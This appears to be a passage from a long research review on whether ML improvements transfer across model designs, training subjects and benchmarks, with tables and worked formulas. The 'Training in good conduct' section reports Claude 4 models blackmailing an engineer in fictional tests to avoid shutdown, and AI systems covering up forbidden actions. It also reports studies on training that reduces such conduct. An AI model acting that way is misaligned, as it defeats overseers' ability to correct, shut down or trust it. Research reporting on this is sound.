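An obvious objection to the 2026 study is that it did not tune the settings for each change. This favors the standard design, because engineers have had years to find a learning rate and other settings that suit it. Zhao and colleagues kept the settings fixed because tuning would have mixed the effect of each change with the effect of the tuning. Narang and colleagues had argued that a useful change should work under a reasonable range of settings.

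This is a good defence if the question is whether a change helps when simply added to an existing model, but a weaker one if the question is what the change could achieve. A laboratory that liked HybridNorm's results would probably adjust the training settings and try again before giving up, and Zhao and colleagues accept that a different training recipe might have stabilised the changes that broke down. They also tested only a simplified version of one change, HyperConnections, because their shared code could not accommodate the full design.

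### ImageNet and other pictures

The same question came up earlier in image recognition, because researchers had developed so many designs on one dataset, ImageNet. Rankings of models held, at least on new pictures of the same kind. On one version of the new test set in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), none of the 13 best models moved more than one place in the rankings.

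The results for other kinds of pictures conflict. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2019) compared 16 networks on 12 datasets. ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on these datasets almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99 when the trained layers were reused unchanged and 0.96 when they were fine-tuned. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) tested models on six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as classifying pictures from satellites or wildlife cameras. The models ranged from 57 to 83 percent accuracy on ImageNet, but on several of the datasets the better ImageNet models were not consistently better. For some tasks, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures) helped when better network designs did not.

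Both studies reused networks already trained on ImageNet, so they tested the designs together with what the networks had learned. Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, tested the designs alone by training 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks from scratch on ImageNet and on eight other datasets. Designs that did well on ImageNet also did well at identifying insects and, to a lesser extent, at classifying corals and skin lesions. Nearly every design detected cracks in concrete almost perfectly, so the choice of design hardly mattered there. Designs that did better on ImageNet tended to do worse at spotting power lines and classifying natural scenes.

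The number of categories explained part of this. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, the insect dataset has 291, and the power-line dataset has two. When Tuggener and colleagues cut ImageNet down to two categories, the designs' errors had practically no relation to their errors on the full version. The correlations were much higher when they compared each dataset with a version of ImageNet that had a similar number of categories.

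Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) found in *ImageNot* that improvements carried over much better. They built a dataset of the same scale as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it, and trained well-known ImageNet designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that there were six designs and that their gains were of similar size on both datasets.

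Differences between the studies help reconcile these findings. Salaudeen and Hardt kept the scale of the data fixed, and scale may partly determine whether improvements carry over. They also compared a few famous designs, each of which had been a clear advance on ImageNet, whereas Tuggener and colleagues drew random designs that all needed about the same amount of computation. Large differences between designs are more likely to persist when the data changes than small ones. Similarly, among the language models, the two severe failures that finished training at 3 billion parameters remained severe failures, while the small improvements changed order.

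### Improvements found by AI systems

AI systems now search for improvements themselves, trying far more variations than a human team could. Trying more variations makes them more likely to find one that works only on the test they are using.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that proposes new network designs, writes the code, trains the models and learns from the results. The system searched for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work, while in linear attention the work only doubles. Starting from a design called DeltaNet, the system ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters. The team then trained five of the resulting designs with 1.3 billion parameters. These beat DeltaNet by an average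 of 0.77 points on tests that had guided the search and by 0.29 points on six new ones, so some of the gain carried over to new tests, but well under half.

The system also condensed its 105 best designs into general rules, mostly about how a network should route information and control its flow. It applied these rules to three other families of models:

| Family | Original score | Score with the rules | Gain |
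|---|---|---|---|
| GLA | 45.55 | 47.60 | +2.05 |
| Mamba2 | 47.84 | 48.19 | +0.35 |
| HGRN2 | 47.67 | 47.81 | +0.14 |

Xu and colleagues point out that the rules fit GLA naturally because its structure resembles DeltaNet's, and that Mamba2 and HGRN2 were already highly optimised. GLA seems to have been mostly catching up, since even with the rules it scored slightly below the other two families' original scores. The gains for Mamba2 and HGRN2 are weak evidence that the rules help them, because each gain comes from one selected variant, and identical baselines in the Tencent study varied by about 0.2 points by chance.

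A more convincing example involves changing the program around a model rather than the model itself. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Arbor, an automated research system that rewrote a program directing a language model to search the web and answer questions. Using a benchmark called BrowseComp, Arbor raised the program's accuracy on 300 test questions from 45.3 to 67.7 percent. The team then ran the program, without further changes, on two other benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 25.5 to 31.5 percent on HLE and from 61 to 69 percent on DeepSearchQA, although the DeepSearchQA scores had margins of error of six to seven points either way.

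In percentage points, roughly a quarter to a third of the improvement carried over. Arbor's main idea was to run several independent searches, collect the evidence for each candidate answer, and choose the answer whose evidence satisfies most of the question's conditions. It makes sense that this would help with other search questions. But some of the gain may come from doing more work per question, since the original program was minimal.

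Jin and colleagues also found that an automated search can produce gains on its practice tasks that mostly fail to carry over to other tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, a rival system, Claude Code, raised its score on the 36 practice tasks from 58.3 to 75.0 percent, but on 53 other tasks it rose only from 69.8 to 71.7 percent. Arbor did slightly worse on the practice tasks but reached 77.4 percent on the others. It accepts a change only if the change also improves the score on the 53 other tasks. This safeguard is useful, but it means those tasks help to choose the final program, so the scores on them are slightly inflated. HLE and DeepSearchQA were not used in the search, so they are better evidence of whether improvements carry over.

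### Which changes carry over

Improvements clearly carry over better when the old and new settings are similar, but the similarity that matters may not be obvious. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied this by having a computer design activation functions for particular tasks. The computer represented each function as a chain of short line segments, trained small networks with it, and adjusted the segments to improve accuracy on unseen examples.

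When Teney and colleagues searched for a better function for sorting images into categories, starting from the standard one, they ended with one almost identical to another already in wide use. Researchers had apparently found a near-optimal choice for this task by trial and error. On 16 datasets of tables, by contrast, the learned functions removed the networks' usual disadvantage against decision trees. The type of answer mattered as well as the type of data. When the networks had to give a handwritten digit's value as a number, instead of choosing among ten categories, the learned functions clearly beat the standard one on the same pictures. The learned functions also helped on related tasks, so they were not tied to a single dataset.

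A small change that needs no special settings also seems more likely to carry over than a complicated one, although the evidence for this comes mainly from the 2021 retest. Some gains grow with compute, so a small experiment can miss them. Wijaya's swaps of designs between molecules, proteins and text were also small experiments and could have missed such gains.

The changes that carry over best are easy to overlook because they become part of the standard design. Two of the small changes that passed the 2021 retest were SwiGLU, an activation function, and RMS normalisation, a simpler way of rescaling numbers. Both are in the baseline that Zhao and colleagues used in 2026. Their 19 changes therefore had to improve on a Transformer that already contained some of the best earlier improvements, which is harder than improving on the original.

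## Does training in one subject make a model better at others?

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a reliable score, so laboratories train language models heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. If the skill spreads to tasks that are harder to score, such as giving advice on a contract, a laboratory could improve its model in every subject by training on those that are easy to check. If it doesn't, each subject needs its own practice material and scoring, and a laboratory that leads in one subject may have no lead in another.

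### Practice and imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) that developers had trained to reason, mostly about mathematics. They used four mathematics tests, four tests of other reasoning (such as programming and planning), and four tests that need little reasoning (such as answering questions in a conversation). To measure transfer, they divided a model's average relative gain outside mathematics by its average relative gain in mathematics. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually had positive transfer. Models trained by imitating worked answers often became worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

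The models also differed in size, design and data, so the team ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, which Alibaba had pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. The team trained one copy on mathematics problems by RL, rewarding each correct final answer. They trained another copy to imitate a larger Qwen model's worked solutions to the same problems, using only solutions with correct final answers.

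On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, the RL copy's score rose from 13.0 to 55.7 percent and the imitation copy's rose to 52.0. Outside mathematics, their scores diverged. In programming, the RL copy rose from 29.7 to 40.6 percent, while the imitation copy fell to 21.9. On a test of following precise instructions, the RL copy stayed at about 70 percent, while the imitation copy fell to 42.

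A likely reason is that RL trains a model on its own attempts, which mostly makes it do more often what it could already do. Imitation pulls the model towards someone else's wording, including habits that have nothing to do with mathematics. Huan and colleagues compared each copy's next-token probabilities with those of the starting model and found that RL had changed them much less. The words that RL promoted most in mathematics answers were logical ones such as "but" and "so", whereas imitation also promoted many irrelevant words.

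They looked for a similar difference in the networks' internal activity, but the results were less convincing. On the mathematics tests, the RL copy's activity had moved less than half as far as the imitation copy's. But on the tests that need little reasoning, where the copies' scores differed most, their activity had moved almost equally far (36.9 against 38.2 on the team's scale).

*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), by Bai, Sun and colleagues including Huan, divided reasoning into five skills: calculating, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and finding errors. Models trained by RL on mathematics stayed fairly balanced across the five, while models trained by imitation improved at one or two and fell below their starting level at others. Both methods brought little improvement on tasks that need no reasoning.

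### The same problems with two models

In their experiment with Qwen and Gemma, Cheng and colleagues used the same problems and the same version of Qwen as Huan and colleagues, so part of their work is close to a replication. The table shows the change in score, in points, on the eight non-mathematical tests that both teams used.

| Test | Huan and colleagues: Qwen, imitation | Huan and colleagues: Qwen, RL | Cheng and colleagues: Qwen, RL | Cheng and colleagues: Gemma, RL |
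|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −7.8 | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | +13.3 | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | +57.9 | +54.7 | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| Medical exams (HEAD-QA) | −2.8 | +2.6 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| Conversation (CoQA) | −8.3 | +18.2 | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | −29.5 | +6.3 | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | −26.9 | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 |
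| Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | −33.4 | +5.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 |

On two of the eight tests, the same model trained on the same subject improved in one laboratory and got worse in the other. The size of the gains is also uncertain. In Huan and colleagues' study, the model's planning score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 percent, and this one test accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the average relative gain they report for RL on other reasoning. But Cheng and colleagues measured the same model at 54.3 percent before training, so much of the planning gain probably came from the model learning to present its answers in the format the test required.

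Gemma's results are harder to reconcile with general transfer. Its scores and Qwen's moved in opposite directions on eight of Cheng and colleagues' 14 non-mathematical tests. Some of these changes were tiny, and the models started from different stages of training, because Google had already trained this version of Gemma to follow instructions. Gemma also had less to gain in mathematics, rising by 2 points on a standard test, MATH500, while Qwen rose by 12. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a model's maker from the effect of its stage of training, but it does show that a gain in mathematics is a poor guide to how scores will change in other subjects.

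Imitation did more damage than RL here too, lowering Gemma's score on all 14 tests and Qwen's on ten. But Qwen learned mathematics better from imitation, scoring 63.0 percent on AIME 2024 against 33.1 percent with RL, so a laboratory that cared only about mathematics might well choose imitation.

Some of the losses reflect changed habits more than lost ability. After imitation, both models scored zero on HaluEval, which asks for a yes or a no. Random guessing would get about half right, so the models had presumably stopped answering in a form that the marking program accepts. In another test, a user wanted five facts about axolotls, and the model had to request them from an outside tool. Qwen made the correct request before RL training. Afterwards it made the same request, but then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the request, which the marking program counted as a failure.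 But on another item, Qwen accepted a false claim about which of two magazines came first, although it had rejected the claim before training and had the older magazine's dates in front of it.

### Which subjects gain

These experiments trained models only on mathematics, so they don't show whether mathematics is unusual. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train separate versions of a smaller Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, using 5,000 problems for each. The table shows how many percentage points each version gained during training.

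| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The model's mathematics score rose by about 20 points whichever subject it trained on, and training on logic problems helped almost as much as training on mathematics. Its logic and puzzle scores each rose mainly from training on that same subject. In the logic problems, the solver has to work out which people on an island always tell the truth and which always lie. Training on these problems raised the model's logic score from 21 to 98 percent, while versions trained on other subjects scored between 26 and 33 percent.

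Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining is the cause. If the model had already read a great deal of mathematics, practice at almost any kind of reasoning might bring that knowledge out. It had probably seen few problems like the logic and puzzle ones, so it had to learn those directly. The researchers did not test this explanation by changing the pretraining data.

Learning to present answers properly may account for part of the pattern. The science test offers four choices, so guessing would score 25 percent, but the model began at around 10 percent. After practising mathematics it scored 19.6 percent, 9 points higher but still worse than guessing. Mathematics scores also rose early in training in all four versions. Learning to finish and present an answer would explain that rise as well as learning to reason would.

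The order of training mattered as well. A model that practised mathematics and then science scored 83 percent in mathematics and 41 in science. When the order was reversed, it scored 78 in mathematics and 25 in science, compared with 38 in science after practising science alone. The later mathematics training had undone much of what the model had learned about science. Practising mathematics, science and logic together avoided this loss, giving scores of 80 percent in mathematics and 40 in science. A developer who mixes subjects in this way can raise many scores at once even if little skill passes from one subject to another.

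### A model of strategy selection

Cheng and colleagues propose an explanation for why training in one subject helps some others and harms the rest. They describe a model as choosing a strategy for a problem and then carrying it out, and argue that RL in one subject affects performance in others mainly by changing which strategy the model chooses.

To see whether RL on mathematics changed the methods Qwen uses, researchers collected 16 of its answers to each of 240 questions before the training and 16 more after it. Another language model grouped the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. One programming question asked for the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given distance apart in a list. Qwen used three methods for it before training and binary search in all 16 answers afterwards. About 13 percent of the answers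 after training used a method that was missing from the 16 earlier answers to the same question. Those methods may be new, or Qwen may have used them too rarely before training for them to appear in 16 samples.

Tests that allow many more attempts mostly suggest that training helps a model use methods it already had. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, training raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 16 to 33 percent. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 25 of them at least once, compared with 27 before training. The planning puzzle BoxNet is an exception, as training raised the number of problems solved at least once from 34 to 51 out of 100.

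The mathematical argument starts with RL on the source subject, which raises the probability of strategies that work on the practice problems and lowers the others. A new problem inherits these changes to the extent that the network represents it similarly to the practice problems. For a strategy *z*, a new problem *x*′ and practice problems *x*₁ to *x*ₙ,

P(*z* | *x*′) ∝ P₀(*z* | *x*′) × ∏ [P(*z* | *x*ᵢ) / P₀(*z* | *x*ᵢ)]^*c*ᵢ,

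where P₀ is the probability before training, P is the probability after it, and *c*ᵢ measures how much the two problems' representations overlap. In words, the model takes its old probability for the strategy and multiplies it by the strategy's growth on each practice problem, giving more weight to problems that resemble the new one.

If training continues for long enough, only the strategies with the most support from practice survive. Call this favoured set *F*. Within it, the strategies keep the proportions they had before training. If *V* is the set of strategies that are valid on the new problem, the chance of success after training is

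P₀(*F* ∩ *V*) / P₀(*F*).

The top line is the starting probability of strategies that are both favoured and valid, and the bottom line is the starting probability of all favoured strategies.

Suppose a model approaches a new problem with strategy A half of the time, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2, and that practice in mathematics favours A and B. After training, C has disappeared, A has risen to 0.625 and B to 0.375. The effect on success depends on what the new problem needs:

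| Strategies that work on the new problem | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 |
| Only C | 0.2 | 0 / 0.8 = 0 |

The same practice can therefore perfect one skill and destroy another. Imitation is riskier in this model because it keeps only the demonstrated strategies. If every worked answer had used A, success in the middle row would fall to zero.

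The same practice can also make one model better at a new problem and another worse. Suppose there is a fourth strategy, D, which practice doesn't favour, and only B and C work on the new problem. A model that starts with A at 0.1, B at 0.3, C at 0.1 and D at 0.5 succeeds 40 percent of the time, and training raises this to 0.3 / 0.4, or 75 percent, mostly by removing D. A model that starts with A at 0.5, B at 0.3, and C and D at 0.1 each also succeeds 40 percent of the time, but training lowers this to 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5 percent, because it strengthens A, which doesn't work. Something like this may have happened to Qwen and Gemma.

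The formula assumes that all subjects share a fixed list of strategies, that each answer uses exactly one of them, and that a valid strategy always leads to a correct answer. It also assumes that the network's representations of problems do not change during training, and that those of different practice problems do not overlap. Finally, it assumes that training runs until the probabilities settle, with only a vanishingly small penalty for moving away from the starting model. Real training breaks most of these conditions. For example, Cheng and colleagues stopped their main runs after a fixed number of steps, and a large part of most tasks is carrying out a valid strategy without mistakes.

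Developers seldom know beforehand which strategies a new task needs, or how closely the network's representation of it resembles its representation of the practice problems. Cheng and colleagues use the model to interpret gains and losses they had already measured. It explains well why transfer can help or hurt, but so far it is little help in predicting which will happen.

### Training in good conduct

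In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, mathematics practice also lowered the models' scores on one test of refusing harmful requests, from 74.0 to 66.3 for Qwen and from 77.1 to 75.9 for Gemma, although the practice problems had nothing to do with safety. Developers train models separately to behave well, and they need this training to transfer to new situations because it cannot cover every situation in which a model could do harm.

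Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mostly to safety training that covered too few situations. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary conversations, and what the models learned from it did not carry over well to work in which they used tools and acted on their own.

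The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios. Its rate of misconduct, averaged over three kinds of scenario, fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3 percent, and with roughly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1 percent.

A much smaller dataset that looked less like the test worked equally well. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced the rate as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on them also had the best overall result in a broader automated audit, where training on test-like scenarios had not reduced misconduct. The reduction depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each reply to fit Anthropic's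 constitution, a document on how Claude should behave and why, and without this step the rate was 19 percent.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The stories were not about blackmail, and the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour carries over better than demonstrations alone. The results support this for the scenarios they tested, but the team worked mainly with small and medium-sized models at one company, and the audit covers a limited set of failures.

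OpenAI had less success with documents and stories about AIs. Its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compared three copies of a model. One was trained on 230,000 texts in which AIs choose well, another on texts in which AIs choose badly, and the third on neither. All three then had the same RL on reasoning tasks. On multiple-choice questions close to the texts, the copy trained on good choices did best and the copy trained on bad choices did worst, as expected. In realistic conversations, the good and bad examples had similar effects on most tests. When the models worked as agents, no two copies differed significantly on average.

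The experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. OpenAI used a single collection of texts about invented scenarios rather than a particular model's character, and deliberately left out other safety training. Anthropic combined its stories with documents about Claude itself and example conversations. OpenAI's result is still good evidence that stories about virtuous AIs are not enough by themselves.

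Fixing one specific problem seems to be easier. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude ran its own training experiments on ten kinds of misconduct, one at a time, and for all ten it improved the models' scores on the target benchmarks without reducing their other abilities. But a better score on a target benchmark is weak evidence of better conduct in general, as the test-like scenarios had already shown.

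In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues' findings are compatible with Lindsey's view, because they measured only how much better one kind of training was than another. They tested mostly Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and had no systematic evidence that the advantage would hold in more capable models.

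## Do AI models improve at everything together?

Across hundreds of finished AI models, those that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of them. A rank correlation is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both tests, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, only somewhat higher than the 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

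### The general factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people in 1904. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the others, and he proposed that all the tests drew on a single ability, general intelligence or *g*. The general factor is the statistical version of this idea, a single dimension that accounts for most of the differences between test-takers across many tests.

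The usual way to find it is principal component analysis. The analyst first rescales every test so that its scores have a variance of 1, which gives twelve tests a total variance of 12. Next, the analyst finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most across test-takers, with the squared weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is called its eigenvalue. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variance, and so on until none is left.

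Suppose that twelve tests all correlate with one another at 0.79. No test is special, so the first component weights them equally, at 1/√12 each. Its variance is

(12 × 1 + 12 × 11 × 0.79) / 12 = 1 + 11 × 0.79 = 9.69,

which is 81 percent of the total of 12. The other eleven components share the remaining 2.31, or 0.21 each.

Real benchmarks come very close to this. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations with scores on twelve benchmarks, taken from a public leaderboard in July 2026. (One model run at two reasoning settings counts as two configurations.) The average correlation was 0.79, the largest eigenvalue was 9.53, and the first component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variance. A small gap from 9.69 is expected, because the average is a rank correlation and the eigenvalue comes from ordinary correlations. The arithmetic shows that a dominant general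 factor is mostly another way of describing high correlations.

Zhu's second eigenvalue was 0.91, well above the 0.21 of the uniform example, so some benchmarks are more closely correlated than others. To test for a second factor, he ran the same analysis on tables of random numbers, where the 95th percentile of the second eigenvalue was 1.57. By that standard there is only one factor. But the standard is hard to meet here, because all eleven eigenvalues after the first added up to only 2.47, and the second would have had to be nearly two-thirds of that total.

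People's scores on different tests are less strongly correlated than AI models' scores. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in people's scores. For twelve equally correlated tests, that implies correlations of about 0.35 to 0.56. But the comparison is limited because AI models, unlike people, are products designed to beat earlier ones on the tests.

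### Newer models and larger models

Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so part of the general factor measures how new a model is. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu subtracted from each score the amount that release date would predict and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. But with only 96 configurations, the 95 percent interval for this fall ran from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the true fall may be zero. Counting each underlying model only once gave a larger fall, of 24.1 points.

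Size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied models on a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor in their scores was apparently a stand-in for the number of parameters. Zhu used dates because developers of the leading models mostly keep that number secret.

The factor is still real, since newer and larger models are more capable, but the headline correlations exaggerate how closely abilities go together among models of the same age. Epoch AI points out that a model from 2019 and one from 2025 will rank the same way on almost any test. Someone choosing between two models released in the same month should expect their ranking to vary more from test to test.

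Zhu also tested whether one number is enough by hiding each benchmark in turn and predicting models' scores on it from the other eleven. One prediction used a model's average score on the eleven, and another used three factors that corresponded roughly to practical work with tools, academic knowledge, and hard physics and reasoning problems. On four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as banking tasks, the average explained 77 percent of the variation and the three factors explained 81 percent. The gain of 3.7 percentage points was small, but its 95 percent interval (1.9 to 5.5) excluded zero. The three factors also did better on seven of the other eight benchmarks.

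This result can be consistent with the finding of a single factor because the two tests check different things. The comparison with random numbers checks whether a second factor is large enough to stand out among 96 configurations, while the prediction checks only whether it holds any useful information. Three factors had an advantage with linear prediction methods but a disadvantage with methods based on decision trees, although the linear methods fitted better overall. One number therefore captures most of what distinguishes these models, but probably not quite all of it.

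### A weaker factor among reasoning models

Krakauer suspects that the general factor is already declining. He grouped models by release date and analysed each group separately, using four older tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
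| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period began with the first reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. According to Krakauer, laboratories had until then all followed the same recipe of training larger models on more text, so their models differed mainly in how far they had taken it. The laboratories then began to specialise, and scores on different tests became less correlated.

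The samples are far too small to support this story. Four models on four tests are too few for a significance test, and replacing a single model could change the last row greatly. The tests were also getting too easy. When every model scores near the maximum, the remaining differences are largely luck, and correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before. The fall between the two middle periods is better evidence, because it also appeared when Krakauer added a harder science test (from 92 to 77 percent), but that comparison had only seven models in each period. When he pooled the models from all periods, the first component of the four tests still explained more than 90 percent of the variance. Zhu's larger sample, taken almost two years after reasoning models arrived, also has one dominant component.

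Krakauer also argues that skills trade off against one another underneath the general factor. When he removed the factor from five tests, the remaining scores were mostly negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24. But the arithmetic of removing the factor would produce this result on its own. The factor weighted the five tests almost equally, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above zero on one test has to be below zero on others. If the five tests have equal remaining variance, the average correlation has to be −1/4. The pairs that stayed positively correlated, competition mathematics with advanced science and school arithmetic with programming, are more informative.

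### Epoch AI's capability scale

Few models have taken all the same tests, which makes it hard to compare models from different years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Their formula for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If it is one unit more capable and α is 2, it scores σ(2), or 88 percent.

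A computer adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores match the known ones as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if a third model shares a benchmark with each of them. Epoch AI publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

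The index is built on the assumption of a single dimension, so it cannot prove that there is one. Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully describe a model, but it predicts well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81 percent of the variation on average. Its errors differ by developer. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and several did worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

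Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025) found the same pattern using a principal component analysis of nearly the same data. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight. A model's score on the second component rose with its performance on tasks that involve using tools, and fell with its performance on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Claude. However, the component was only borderline significant, and Burnham had to fill in many missing scores with those of similar models.

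His first component accounted for only about half of the variance, compared with 79 percent in Zhu's analysis. His benchmarks were much more varied and included computer games, video and operating a desktop computer. The two analyses also differed in their models and in how they handled gaps in the data, but the comparison suggests that a general factor looks strongest when the tests are most alike.

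Gregory Lewis describes a further weakness of the scale in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). As with IQ, the modelling assumptions determine the size of a point, so ten more points near the top of the index need not be the same increase in ability as ten more near the bottom. Epoch AI also warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index, and that a highly specialised model can score low despite being excellent in its own field. It now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity.

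### One ability or many investments

Burnham offers two explanations for why scores rise together. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and anything that improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but they do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

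Both worlds produce a general factor. Imagine that practice in one subject never helps in another, and that laboratories differ in how much they can spend but always divide the money evenly between subjects. Let each score be the sum of two parts, one that depends on total spending and has a variance of 4, and one that is luck in that subject and has a variance of 1. Any two scores then correlate at

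4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

That is almost the same as Zhu's average, with no transfer at all. The factor therefore cannot show that any single advance is general. A lab could have raised twelve scores with one discovery or with twelve separate training datasets, and the table would look the same.

Evidence about training suggests a mixture. Some skill transfers between subjects, but Yang and colleagues' experiment with a small Qwen model showed that training on several subjects together can raise several scores at once even when little transfers between them. Burnham thinks the heavy spending on specialised training material for particular industries is better evidence for the contingent world than the second component is, but concedes that developers might spend the money even if skills transferred very well. In the contingent world, progress could still be broad, but only while developers kept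 paying for each part of it.

He suggests finding an unusual test that nobody has trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor, but outsiders don't know what the models have trained on. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, came fairly close by adapting three tests that psychologists use on people and giving them to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models' overall scores on the three tests correlated strongly with their average on standard benchmarks (0.86). But scores on one part, puzzles in which the model picks the picture missing from a three-by-three pattern, had almost no correlation with that average (0.09). Both figures are imprecise because there were only ten models. Still, the same researchers had found a general factor that covered 75 percent of the variance in ten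 standard benchmarks, and it didn't help predict which models could do the picture puzzles.

### Pictures, consistency and learning from experience

A general factor describes differences between models, so if every model fails at something, the analysis won't show that weakness. The choice of tests can also hide a weakness. None of Zhu's twelve benchmarks uses images, because too few models had scores on the one candidate that did.

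In one of Haznitrama and colleagues' tests, the model searches for tokens hidden in boxes and has to use a record of its earlier moves to rule boxes out. In one version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only pictures of the boxes, and 0.99 when it also got a written description, which contained no extra information about the game. GPT-5 could evidently do the reasoning but had trouble reading the pictures.

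Models have improved a lot since then, but vision is still a weak point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with it than with text and symbols. The team started from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the exam shows where models fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

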